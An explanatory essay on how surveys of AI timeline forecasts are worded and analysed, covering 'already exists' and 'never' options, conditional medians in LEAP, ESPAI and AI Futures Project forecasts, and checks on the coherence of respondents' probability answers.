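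If Elena's 20% comes from the wording, it is a guess about what the pollster meant. Learning more about AI wouldn't change it much, but one more sentence in the definition might move it to 0% or 100%.

A respondent can be clear about the definition of AGI and still not know whether any existing system meets it. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, measured the same model, Astra, at 62.7% with its standard software and at 99.9% with software that kept the model's reasoning between requests. A forecaster who had seen only one of these scores would have had a very different idea of what Astra could do than one who had seen only the other. ARC Prize also warns that a near-perfect score doesn't prove a system is AGI, so a respondent who knows what a system can do must still decide whether it fits the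 question's wording.

Outsiders know even less about systems that developers have not released. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model had produced the proposed proof and that Astra had then helped to formalise and verify it. AGI Society uses the case to distinguish what one system can do from what a company's systems can do together. If "exists" in a survey question includes systems inside a laboratory, respondents have to guess about systems they have never used, and they could reasonably put some probability on one of them qualifying.

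Brockman also suggested that people may look back on this period as the time when AGI was created. A forecaster who agrees could believe that AGI exists and still expect years to pass before most experts say so. Her answer then depends on whether the question is about when AGI exists or when experts recognise it. If Elena expects experts to take three years to recognise AGI, whenever it appears, all her dates become three years later for a question about recognition. Her median becomes 9.8 years. Her 10% quantile, which had no future date before, becomes exactly three years. A reader would naturally take that for a forecast of technical progress, but it comes from the 20% probability she gives to AGI already existing, which requires no further progress.

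By contrast, Metaculus backdates AGI to a system's first public description, so uncertainty about whether a future vote will count one of today's models as AGI puts some probability on dates that have already passed.

A respondent may have all these doubts at once. When someone gives some probability that AGI already exists, the most direct way to tell the doubts apart is to ask which system they have in mind. Someone who names a product that millions of people use is probably applying a loose definition. An answer such as "something OpenAI hasn't released" suggests doubt about abilities, while a person who says that historians will decide is thinking about recognition.

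### Anthropic's questions about the present

Surveys that ask separately about today's AI can show where two groups differ. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the August 2026 answers of 10,980 US adults and 1,334 members of Anthropic's staff. A Korean summary of that report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), describes eight tasks, ranging from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. For each task, people said when AI would be able to do it as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any employer would use it.

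TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of Anthropic's staff and about a quarter of the public thought AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study. Nine in ten of the staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Both figures include the quarter who thought it already could, which makes the groups' expectations of future progress look closer than they are. Among people who thought AI couldn't do the task yet, about 87% of the staff expected it to succeed by 2027 (65 of the remaining 75 percentage points), compared with about 17% of the public (13 of the remaining 75). The groups differ by a factor of five on this measure and by a little over two in the cumulative figures.

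TecnoAndroid draws another conclusion from the shared quarter. If staff were more optimistic only because they had access to better models, they should also have rated present AI more highly. For this task, inside knowledge doesn't seem to have raised the probability they gave to present AI by much. It may still have had some effect, because people who work with AI all day also see more of its failures, which could have cancelled out the effect of seeing better models. Some staff may also have answered only about publicly available models.

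Park reports that between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and that Sacher and colleagues excluded them from each result. A quarter of the people with an opinion is therefore only about 20% to 22% of all adults surveyed. Anthropic's staff could not choose "don't know", though they could skip a question.

Park describes one question about when AI could do each of the eight tasks, with results for now, 2027 and 2030, so "now" was probably one of the possible answers. There doesn't appear to have been a separate first question about present ability. This format is closer to what Cybernews did than to a two-step design.

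Another Anthropic survey in 2026 did ask about the present separately. The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most* reports that about 9,700 Claude users estimated how much of their work AI could do on its own today and in twelve months. Nearly six in ten expected the share to rise. People in jobs where AI can do a lot expected increases similar to those expected by people in jobs where it can do little. An analyst who had only the twelve-month estimates might have mistaken differences in how much AI can already do in each job for disagreement about progress.

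The same users also varied in their judgements of present AI. Those with at least 15 years of experience thought AI could do about ten percentage points less of their work than those in their first year did. Their jobs probably contain harder work, but they may also have stricter standards for doing a task well. A question about today's AI therefore has its own measurement problems, even though people can try the systems themselves.

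### Ways to ask

An "already exists" option is the simplest remedy, since it adds one line to the list of dates and takes respondents no extra time. It works well for people who are sure. Elena, however, gives AGI only a 20% chance of being here already. If the list had a bracket for six to ten years, she would tick it because it contains her median, and the results would not record her 20%. Someone who is 55% sure that AGI exists would tick "already exists", and the results would not show what she thinks about the other 45%.

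The pollster can first ask for the probability separately, "How likely is it that a system meeting this definition exists today?" Elena would answer 20%. The pollster must then make clear whether the next question assumes that AGI doesn't exist yet. If Elena gives her overall median of 6.8 years and the analyst mistakes it for her median under that assumption, the formula counts her 20% twice and gives a median of 4.6 years.

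The pollster can prevent this by stating an assumption in the question, such as "Suppose that no system existing today meets the definition. By what year would you expect one to?" Elena would answer "in ten years". On its own, this wording doesn't record the 20%, but it is the best way to compare opinions about future progress, because people can answer it whether they think AGI is probably here or find the idea ridiculous. A respondent convinced that AGI is here does have to imagine being wrong. She may suppose that today's systems are weaker than she thinks or that the definition is stricter, and her date could depend on which she chooses.

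A pollster could also name a system that does not count, for example by adding "GPT-6 Astra does not meet this definition". This short addition removes much of the doubt about wording, and respondents no longer have to guess how impressive the pollster expects AGI to be. But it replaces their judgement with the pollster's. A respondent who thinks Astra meets the definition must now work out which unwritten condition it fails. The example also goes out of date quickly, and changing it between rounds would change the question. It leaves open whether stronger systems that are still in the laboratory count.

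| Wording | What it would record for Elena | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| "Already exists" as an option | Six to ten years | Loses any chance below 50% |
| Probability for today, then dates with no assumption stated | 20%, then either 6.8 or 10 years | The analyst can't tell which date she means |
| Dates given "not yet" | 10 years | Loses the 20% |
| Probability for today, then dates given "not yet" | 20%, then 10 years | Takes two questions |
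| A named system that doesn't count | Depends on why she said 20% | The pollster decides a disputed case |

If a survey has room for more than one question, it is best to ask for the probability that AGI already exists, and then for the dates by which respondents expect it if it does not. The analyst can combine the two answers with the formula above, and readers who distrust the answers about the present can ignore them and still have a usable forecast. If there is room for only one question, it is better to ask for probabilities for fixed years, starting with the current one. Elena would then answer 20%, 60%, 80% and 95%. These answers contain all the necessary information, and the question needs no special option.

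### Whether the option suggests its own answer

One objection to offering "already exists" is that the option itself leads some people to choose it. Respondents infer from it that the pollster takes the idea seriously and that other people may well choose it. The option also adds another early answer to the list, and Fox and Clemen's experiments showed that people tend to spread their answers across the options they are given. A researcher who would never have called a chatbot AGI might start to wonder after seeing the option in a survey.

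Leaving out the option that AGI already exists also isn't neutral, because a list that begins with "within two years" implies that AGI is not here yet. Since both lists can influence respondents, it is useful to measure how much each one shifts the answers.

Cybernews's results put a very rough limit on one part of the effect. Playtech reports that only 5.9% of the same respondents, or about six people, said that superintelligence already exists. Careless clicking, or a habit of choosing the first answer on a list, should have produced about as many of these answers for superintelligence as for AGI, so it can explain only about a quarter of the 22.3% for AGI. But a suggestion probably works best on an answer that people already find half plausible, and far more people find it plausible that AGI exists than that superintelligence does. The real effect on the AGI question could therefore be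 larger.

A randomised test would settle much of this. Researchers from the same source, with the same definition of AGI, would receive one of four versions by chance:

1. Dates only, starting with "within two years".
2. The same dates, with "already exists" in front.
3. Dates only, with the first bracket split into "within one year" and "one to two years".
4. A probability for today, followed by dates given "not yet".

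The test should compare the share of respondents who expect AGI within two years, counting those who answer "already exists", rather than the share who give that answer alone, because two of the lists don't contain it. If the share is the same for the first two lists, the people who chose "already exists" would otherwise have picked the earliest date. The third list has as many answers as the second, so a difference between those two can't come from the number of options. The fourth version would show how many people assign some probability to AGI already existing, which the lists would not reveal.

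Each group needs about 380 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference, such as 47% against 37%. With Cybernews's 103 respondents split into two groups, only a difference of more than 25 points could be detected reliably. ESPAI, with 1,580 respondents in its latest round, is just large enough to test all four versions.

If more people say AGI already exists when the survey offers that option, the option might have persuaded them, or it might have let people who already believed it say so instead of assuming a stricter definition. The researchers could include a control question about something that hasn't happened, such as a human landing on Mars, since any "already" answers to it would be mistakes. They could also ask everyone who chose "already exists" to name the system and what it does that meets the definition. People who can answer easily probably held the view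 before the survey.

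## "Never", time limits and the upper tail

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that in 2021 the forecaster Eli Lifland gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Transformative AI is roughly AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's. The forecast leaves about a third of the probability for arrival after 2100 or never. This is coherent because a cumulative probability doesn't have to reach 100% by any particular year, and it stays below 100% for anyone who thinks the event may never happen.

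Lifland's median for the arrival of transformative AI was 2060. If a pollster had instead asked him when it would arrive, assuming it arrived this century, his median would have been the date by which the probability of arrival reached one-third, half of the two-thirds he gave to this century. Linear interpolation between his figures gives 2050, ten years earlier, even though the forecast is the same.

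### Room for "never"

A pollster who names dates and asks for probabilities doesn't need a "never" option, because a doubtful respondent can give a figure below 100% for every date. The lack of one causes more trouble when the pollster names probabilities and asks for dates. A respondent who thinks there is an 85% chance that AGI will ever arrive can give dates for a 10% and a 50% chance, but has no date for a 90% chance. Without a "never" box, she must leave the answer blank or invent a number. Some of the answers behind ESPAI's mean wait of about 457,000 years for a 90% chance of HLMI may have been attempts to write "never" as a number.

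If the survey offered a "never" box, as Müller and Bostrom's did in 2012–13, Farah could tick it for the 90% date and still think AGI very likely. Her answer would mean only that she gives AGI less than a 90% chance of arriving by any date, however distant. Ticking "never" for the 10% date would be a much stronger claim, so a count of "never" answers means little unless we know which probability the question asked about.

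In polls that allow only one answer per person, a "never" option has the same weakness as an "already exists" option, because someone who sees a 45% chance that AGI is impossible could reasonably choose a date.

The analyst must also decide how to treat "never" answers. Suppose ten people give their 50% dates as 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060, 2080 and three times "never". If "never" counts as later than any date, the group's median is 2055, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. If the analyst drops the three "never" answers, the median is 2045. That figure covers only people who think AGI will probably arrive, which readers may not notice unless the analyst reports the omission.

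### LEAP's AGI question

LEAP avoided most of these problems in its survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026 by asking for the chance and the date separately. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they would expect this, assuming it happens.

The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by 2025 performance. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the institute's report gives a shorter definition, in which a commercial system outperforms top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This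 is looser in most ways, since it has no cost limit, doesn't require success in every occupation and doesn't require a panel to agree, but "top human performance" is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. Supposing that it does, the median answers were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. Multiplying by 80% turns these into overall probabilities:

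| By | Probability if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is the date at which the last column reaches 50%. This requires a conditional probability of 0.50 ÷ 0.80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so linear interpolation puts the median halfway between 2050 and 2065, in 2057 or 2058. The institute explains in the text that the 2050 date is conditional, but its heading reads "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". A reader who sees only the heading will think there is a 50% chance by 2050, when the published figures imply 40%.

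The overall 75% date is impossible to recover because it corresponds to a conditional probability of 93.75%, and the last published point before the end of the century is 75%, in 2065. A straight line from there to the end of 2099 gives about 2091, but the true date could be 2070 if most of the remaining probability falls soon after 2065, or 2099 if it falls late. There is no overall 90% date before 2100.

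Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. Their overall probability by 2047 is therefore 40%, so their overall median is later. The report gives no 75% date from which to estimate how much later.

The effect of the "if" depends heavily on the first answer. The next table keeps the experts' conditional dates and changes only the chance of agreement before 2100.

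| Chance before 2100 | Conditional probability needed | Overall median |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2050 |
| 90% | 55.6% | 2053 |
| 80% | 62.5% | 2057 or 2058 |
| 60% | 83.3% | about 2077 |
| 50% | 100% | end of the century |
| Below 50% | impossible | none before 2100 |

The experts' remaining 20% also covers outcomes other than "never": AGI that arrives after 2100, AGI that costs too much to qualify, and AGI that most of the panel refuses to recognise.

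**Medians from different people.** These calculations treat the median expert as one person with one set of beliefs. The expert in the middle on probability may be someone else than the expert in the middle on dates, as in this imaginary panel of three:

| | Chance before 2100 | Median year if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 60% | 2050 | 30% |
| Expert B | 80% | 2080 | 10% |
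| Expert C | 95% | 2035 | 76% |
| Median of the column | 80% | 2050 | 30% |

Combining the first two medians gives a 40% chance by 2050, but the median of the experts' own probabilities is 30%. In a real panel, the combined figure could just as easily be too low. Experts in LEAP disagree enough for this to matter. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in expert forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. The institute could resolve this by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking medians.

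The conditional date also weights every panelist's answer equally. A panelist who thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving before 2100 still has to name a year, and that year counts as much as one from a colleague who is certain it will arrive by then.

### Conditions about the world

ESPAI asks respondents to its HLMI question to assume that science continues without major disruption. Unlike LEAP's "if", this assumption doesn't imply that HLMI will happen, so respondents can still think it impossible. But it excludes many of the outcomes in which a war, a collapse or a worldwide ban delays HLMI.

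Suppose Goran thinks there is a 20% chance of a disruption that would delay AGI by more than a century. If there is no disruption, he gives the same probabilities as Ana in the first example: 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. These are his answers when the question rules out disruption. When the question allows for it, his 10% date is 6 years away, his median is 29 years away and he has no 90% date within 100 years. Ruling out disruption therefore barely changes the lower tail, brings the median forward by nine years and removes most of the upper tail.

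The AI Futures Project changed the condition on its forecasts partway through a series. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) specifies that the dates now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without being slowed by, for example, government intervention. The project's earlier documentation implied that its forecasters had allowed for such slowdowns, but they hadn't thought much about it, and some had assumed there would be none.

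The project considers the new version more informative than a forecast that tries to weigh possible slowdowns. The new version does separate a technical question from a political one. But someone deciding whether to begin a ten-year training programme needs the overall probability, and must now estimate for themselves how likely a slowdown is.

Other conditions can affect both tails. In an older survey that AI Impacts summarises, participants gave their best guesses for several milestones, assuming that funding would stay at its existing level. This rules out both a funding collapse that would delay AGI and a boom that would bring it forward. Funding has since boomed, so a date from that survey could be badly wrong even if it was a good answer to the question asked.

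### The most likely year, the median and the mean

Unless AGI already exists, it can't arrive before today, but it can arrive arbitrarily late. Most timeline distributions therefore rise fairly soon to a peak at the most likely year, the mode, and then fall slowly. The median comes later because more than half of the probability usually lies beyond the peak. The mean is later still because it also depends on how far beyond the peak that probability extends.

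A project with ten steps shows why the peak comes early. If each step has a 90% chance of finishing on schedule, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do is 0.9^10, or about 35%, which leaves about a 65% chance that at least one runs late. The schedule without delays is still the best single prediction, because no particular delay is nearly as likely.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports Lifland's December 2025 forecast for an "automated coder", an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. He gave it a 10% probability of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His 90% date is more than fifty years after his median, which is five years after his 10% date.

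Even if the event always happened at the earliest moment these figures allow, the mean would be 2035:

0.1 × 2026 + 0.4 × 2027.5 + 0.4 × 2032.5 + 0.1 × 2085 ≈ 2035.

Spreading the probability evenly between the points gives a mean of about 2047, even with all of the last tenth placed in 2085. A small chance of a very long wait adds many years to the mean. Lifland had moved the 90% date from his model's 2062 to 2085. Delaying only the last tenth of the probability by those 23 years adds 2.3 years to the mean but doesn't change the median.

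Lifland gave later dates mainly because the model might have unknown mistakes or omissions. A third forecaster at the project made a similar adjustment in 2026. The model gave the automated coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. The forecaster thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubled the probability that it would not arrive by January 2035.

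A question that asks for a "best guess" leaves the respondent to choose between these summaries. AI Impacts thinks that most participants in the older survey probably gave their medians, but one participant's best guesses don't fit their own confidence intervals. With a long upper tail, two people with identical beliefs can give answers years apart if one reports the most likely year and the other reports the median.

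### What the 2027 in "AI 2027" meant

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might advance to superintelligence. Many readers assumed its writers thought AGI was more likely than not by 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, that 2027 remained his most likely year, and that other members of the team had later medians. Lifland's was 2031. In AXRP's *50*, a podcast episode from August 2026, Lifland added that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing and was close to the team's most likely year.

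The difference caused confusion when the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025. According to the project, *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* all compared the old most likely year with the new model's output. Some also presented dates based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's. The project concedes that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

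Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved back by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. His most likely year moved back by only one, from 2027 to 2028, and he gave AGI a 27% chance of arriving by then. Comparing his old most likely year with his new median mixes the two measures and gives a misleading delay of about three and a half years.

The newspapers' comparison was also flawed because the model's headline date came from setting every input to its median, which isn't the same as taking the median of the results. For example, a forecast might have two independent stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. Setting both stages to their median of one year gives a total of two years. But there is only a 36% chance that both stages take one year. There is a 48% chance that just one of them takes ten, for a total of 11 years, and a 16% chance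 that both do, so the median total is 11 years.

The most likely year suits a scenario, which has to describe one course of events, but it is a poor choice for a title because readers treat a named year as a deadline.

Since then, the project has published separate forecasts for three milestones. "Top-expert AI" in the table means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is also the project's current definition of AGI. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

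| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, median (April 2026) | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Top-expert AI, median (January 2026) | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Top-expert AI, median (April 2026) | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| Superintelligence, 10% date (January 2026) | 2027 | 2028 |
| Superintelligence, 90% date (January 2026) | 2195 | 2165 |

The April figures come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved the medians for top-expert AI about a year and a half earlier. The later 2026 update moved the project's dates slightly earlier again.

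Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% dates for superintelligence are 168 years apart, and Lifland's are 137 years apart. Kokotajlo is well known for expecting AGI soon, and his 10% date is earlier than Lifland's, but he puts so much probability in the upper tail that his 90% date is thirty years later. In December 2025 he had deliberately kept his median the same while adding probability at both ends, including about a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

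Because of the confusion over slowdowns, it isn't clear what the last 10% of probability, beyond 2195, includes. It may include wars and bans, or only the possibility that superintelligence is extremely hard to build. The same forecaster's 90% date should be earlier under the new condition, even if nothing about AI has changed.

### People who can't name a median

Unlike Farah, someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of ever arriving has no median. A person might also have no idea where the median lies. The commenter who drew a year at random in the 2025 Effective Altruism Forum poll held this view and gave several arguments for it.

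The commenter's main point was that nobody yet has the correct theory of intelligence. AGI may be close if it needs only much larger versions of today's neural networks, but it is probably far off if it needs a detailed copy of the human brain's wiring. Prominent researchers who are confident they know how to reach AGI have proposed quite different approaches. The commenter also doubted that anyone has ever been able to predict when basic scientific problems would be solved, and cited the physicist David Deutsch's argument that predicting the content of future knowledge would mean already having it.

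Deutsch's argument applies more to the content of discoveries than to their timing. A patent office doesn't know what people will invent next year, but it can forecast roughly how many applications it will receive. AGI is harder to forecast because it is a single event with no earlier cases to count, so the doubt about timing remains serious.

The same commenter did put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. Someone can coherently have a firm view about the next ten years and none about the next two hundred, just as a geologist may be sure that a quiet volcano won't erupt this week without having any idea in which century it will. Probabilities for nearer dates can therefore be meaningful even when the respondent can't give a median, and they can be checked sooner.

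But this figure is hard to reconcile with the commenter's argument that nobody knows the right theory. Suppose the commenter gave a 1% chance to the theory that larger versions of today's networks are enough, and thought that in that case AGI had a 2% chance of arriving by 2035. That alone comes to 1 in 5,000, twice the stated limit. To stay within the limit, the commenter would have to be remarkably sure that this theory is wrong.

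A respondent might give a 5% chance of AGI by 2035 and 15% by 2045, but decline to give probabilities for later dates. A survey that asks about fixed dates can record those two answers and leave the rest blank. If it asks only for a median year, the respondent will either skip the question or give a year they don't believe.

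## Checking the quantiles of one respondent

Respondents who fill in every box can still contradict themselves. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 30% chance by 2045 has made a mistake, because no single probability distribution fits both figures. Answers are coherent if they all fit one distribution. An analyst can check coherence without knowing anything about AI, but it is a low standard, since a coherent forecast can still be strange or bad.

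### Five checks in order

A survey that collects the relevant answers could run five checks, starting with the simplest. Querying an answer means asking the respondent about it, repairing it means changing it without asking, and rejecting it means leaving it out.

| Check | Answer that fails | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Every probability is between 0% and 100% | 20%, 60% and 110% in 10, 20 and 40 years | Query, and reject if there is no reply |
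| The probability never falls as the date gets later | 40%, 30% and 30% in 10, 20 and 40 years | Query, and reject if there is no reply |
| The dates are in the same order as the probabilities | 10% in 30 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 10 | Query, or repair if the order is exactly reversed |
| "Already", the future periods and "never" add up to 100% | 10% already, 30% by 2035, 30% from 2036 to 2050, 20% later, 20% never | Repair a rounding error, query anything larger |
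| The stated median matches the probability for that year | Median of 2045, but a 30% chance by 2045 | Query, and keep both answers |

A figure of 110% could be a slip for 100% or for 11%, and only the respondent knows which. A slip that makes the figures too small passes the first check. A respondent who types 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 into boxes marked with a percent sign probably means 10%, 30% and 50%. But a committed sceptic might mean 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.5%, so the analyst shouldn't multiply by 100 without asking the respondent.

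Hana's probabilities, in the second row, add up to 100%, so she probably gave a separate chance for each period instead of cumulative probabilities. The running totals are 40%, 70% and 100%, which are coherent. They would also make her certain of AGI within 40 years, a view strong enough to be worth confirming.

Another respondent, Igor, answers 20%, 60% and 50%, which don't look like shares of a whole. A standard statistical repair, isotonic regression, finds the closest sequence that never decreases. Here it replaces his last two answers with their average, 55%. The result is coherent, but it gives AGI no chance of arriving between year 20 and year 40, which Igor almost certainly doesn't believe. If nobody can ask him what he meant, rejecting his answer is safer.

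Giving a lower probability for a later date is not always a mistake. In its 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts asked how likely it is that HLMI "exists" in 10, 20 and 40 years. Read literally, this asks about each date separately, so a respondent who fears a war that destroys the machines could give a lower figure for year 40 than for year 20. The instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted should rule this out, but not every respondent will realize that. The FAOL question avoids the ambiguity by asking about arrival "within the next" 10, 20 and 50 years.

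In the third row, Jun's dates are in reverse order. He may have taken "90%" to mean that he was 90% sure AGI is at least 10 years away, which is the same as giving it a 10% chance of arriving sooner. Reversing the dates to 10, 20 and 30 years would then recover what he meant. An answer of 10, 5 and 50 years is harder to correct. Sorting it gives 5, 10 and 50, but the respondent may have meant a median of 15 or 25 and left out a digit.

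Three equal answers, such as 20, 20 and 20 years, pass the check. Taken literally, they put at least 80% of the probability on a single moment, so the respondent probably entered one best guess three times.

Kira's five figures in the fourth row add up to 110%. She may have counted her 10% for "already" again in the 30% for arrival by 2035. If so, removing the duplicate brings the total to 100% and leaves a 30% chance of AGI by 2035. The usual correction, dividing every figure by the total, would put that chance at 36%. Rescaling is fine when the total is 99% or 101%, but here it would hide a misunderstanding.

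Leo's answers in the last row differ by 20 percentage points, which is too much to be due to rounding. He may have given the date he would expect *if* AGI arrives at all. If he thinks there is a 60% chance that it ever will, then his probability of AGI by 2045 is half of that, or 30%, and his two answers are consistent. Or he may have given the year in which he thinks AGI is most likely to arrive.

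A survey can run this last check without asking the same question twice. If a respondent's 10%, 50% and 90% dates are 5, 20 and 50 years away, the probability she gives for AGI arriving within 30 years should lie between 50% and 90%. This check isn't possible in ESPAI, because each respondent is asked either for dates or for probabilities, not both.

Economic forecasters also sometimes give medians that don't match their probabilities. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, people give a single figure for growth or inflation and probabilities for a set of ranges. Joseph Engelberg, Charles Manski and Jared Williams found in 2009 that the two usually match, but when they don't, the single figure tends to be more favourable. Clements (2025) returns to the problem in *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited*. If AI researchers' stated medians also lean towards what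 they hope for, a survey that keeps only the medians will be biased.

### What ESPAI, LEAP and Metaculus do

ESPAI's form accepts answers that are out of order, and the researchers remove them afterwards. Grace and colleagues list the removed answers in an appendix. Each answer in this table consists of three dates, each with a probability.

| Reason for removal | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability fell over time | 92 | 555 |
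| Probabilities added up to 100%, and the same person gave falling ones elsewhere | 27 | 117 |
| No number for a probability | 6 | 21 |
| No number for a year | 15 | 95 |
| Incomplete | 79 | 568 |
| Timeline answers before removals | 5,218 | 17,793 |

Falling probabilities accounted for 1.8% of the timeline answers in 2022 and 3.1% in 2023. In 2023 they came from 206 of the 2,752 people who answered timeline questions, or 7.5%. (Another passage in the appendix says 196 people, which makes little difference.)

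These 206 people gave an average of 2.7 falling answers each, while respondents overall answered between six and seven timeline questions on average. If everyone had made slips at the same rate, about 500 people would have made at least one, and few would have made more. Because the errors are concentrated in so few people, most of the 206 probably misunderstood the question rather than mistyped a number. If so, a follow-up question could have recovered their real opinions.

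The rule about totals of 100% targets people who make Hana's mistake but whose figures happen to rise. Someone who expects a 20% chance in the first period, 30% in the second and 50% in the third might type those numbers, which would pass the check on order. A respondent who understood the question could give the same numbers, so Grace and colleagues removed such answers only when the person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. The rule misses anyone who left some probability for later dates or for "never", because their three figures total less than 100%.

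Grace and colleagues also corrected some answers. Where the form asked for a number of years, they treated any answer from 2000 to 3000 as a calendar year, so an answer of 2033 given in 2023 became 10 years. This would have changed an intended answer of 2,500 years to 477, but such answers must be rare.

In 2022, the survey researchers replaced answers of "never" and "infinity" with the longest wait any other respondent gave. In 2023, they used 100 million years. These 100-million-year replacements probably explain the mean wait of about 457,000 years for a 90% chance of HLMI, since four of them among roughly 875 answers would alone produce that mean. The researchers report that the choice of 100 million made no difference to their analysis, which averages probabilities rather than years.

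The survey software could have prevented many of the errors. The timeline questions have plain number boxes, but ESPAI's question about how good or bad HLMI will be for humanity shows a running total and asks for probabilities that add up to 100%. Grace and colleagues had no answers to remove from that question because the form didn't allow invalid ones.

LEAP's spring 2026 AGI question asks panelists for dates on the assumption that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. A panelist's 25%, 50% and 75% dates must therefore be in order and must also all fall before 2100. A 75% date of 2110 contradicts the assumption, and the panelist has probably given an overall forecast instead. Multiplying that forecast by the chance of agreement would count the panelist's doubt about agreement twice.

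On Metaculus, users usually forecast a date by dragging sliders that move and stretch a ready-made curve. The cumulative version of such a curve can't fall, so the quantiles can't be out of order. A user can still submit a curve that doesn't match their beliefs, for instance by barely touching the sliders, and no coherence check would detect the mismatch.

### Coherent but odd answers

A set of answers can pass every check and still imply a strange view of the future. This is easiest to see from the yearly hazard, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before.

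Suppose a respondent gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years and a 30% chance within 20. The chance that AGI is still absent then drops from 90% at year 10 to 70% at year 20. If AGI is absent at year 10, the chance that it is still absent at year 20 is therefore 70 ÷ 90, or 77.8%. The tenth root of 0.778 is 0.975, so if the yearly chance is constant over that decade, AGI has a 2.5% chance of arriving in any year before which it hasn't already arrived.

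The next table does this for the median answers of ESPAI's two groups in 2023, as if one person had given each set.

| Answers | Period | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30% and 50% in 10, 20 and 40 years | Years 0 to 10 | 1.05% |
| | Years 10 to 20 | 2.5% |
| | Years 20 to 40 | 1.7% |
| 10%, 50% and 90% in 5, 20 and 50 years | Years 0 to 5 | 2.1% |
| | Years 5 to 20 | 3.8% |
| | Years 20 to 50 | 5.2% |

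The first set of answers implies a hazard that rises and then falls. The respondent thinks AGI is unlikely for ten years, has its best chance in the second decade, and becomes less likely again if that decade passes without it. She might believe that today's methods need ten more years to mature and will then either succeed or turn out to be a dead end.

But she may have no such theory. A constant hazard of 1.7% a year would give 16%, 29% and 50% for the same dates. Only the first differs much from her answers, and a person who thinks in round numbers could easily write 10% instead of 16%. A six-point difference is too small to show that she holds a particular belief about the 2030s.

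A hazard can also fall without anyone expecting progress to slow down. Suppose a forecaster gives equal probability to two theories, one in which AGI has a 6% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, and another in which that chance is 0.5%. Her hazard today is the average, 3.25%. After twenty years without AGI it drops to 1.8%, and after forty to 1.0%. Each theory's hazard is constant, so hers falls only because each year without AGI makes the first theory less credible.

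**A hazard that keeps rising.** The second set of answers fits a Weibull curve, a standard formula for waiting times. Its shape parameter is 1 if the hazard is constant and higher if the hazard rises. With a median of 20 years and a shape of 1.3, the chance of AGI within *t* years is

1 − 2^(−(*t*/20)^1.3).

This gives 11% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 50, which almost exactly matches the respondent's three answers. The hazard rises slowly, by about 23% each time the number of years doubles.

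A respondent who gives these answers must believe that progress accumulates, so that a year without AGI is mostly a year closer to it. She must also be nearly certain that AGI is possible, and a long wait must not discourage her much. If AGI hasn't arrived after 50 years, the formula gives a median wait of another 11 years, compared with 20 today. Some people would accept that, but those who would expect a much longer wait after 50 years without AGI should move their 90% date later.

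Some patterns look like mistakes but have a possible explanation. Answers of 20%, 21% and 70% in 10, 20 and 40 years imply a hazard of 2.2% a year in the first decade, 0.13% in the second and 4.7% over the following two decades. The respondent may have mistyped the 21%, or she may expect governments to ban the development of AGI in the 2030s and lift the ban later, and one follow-up question would settle which.

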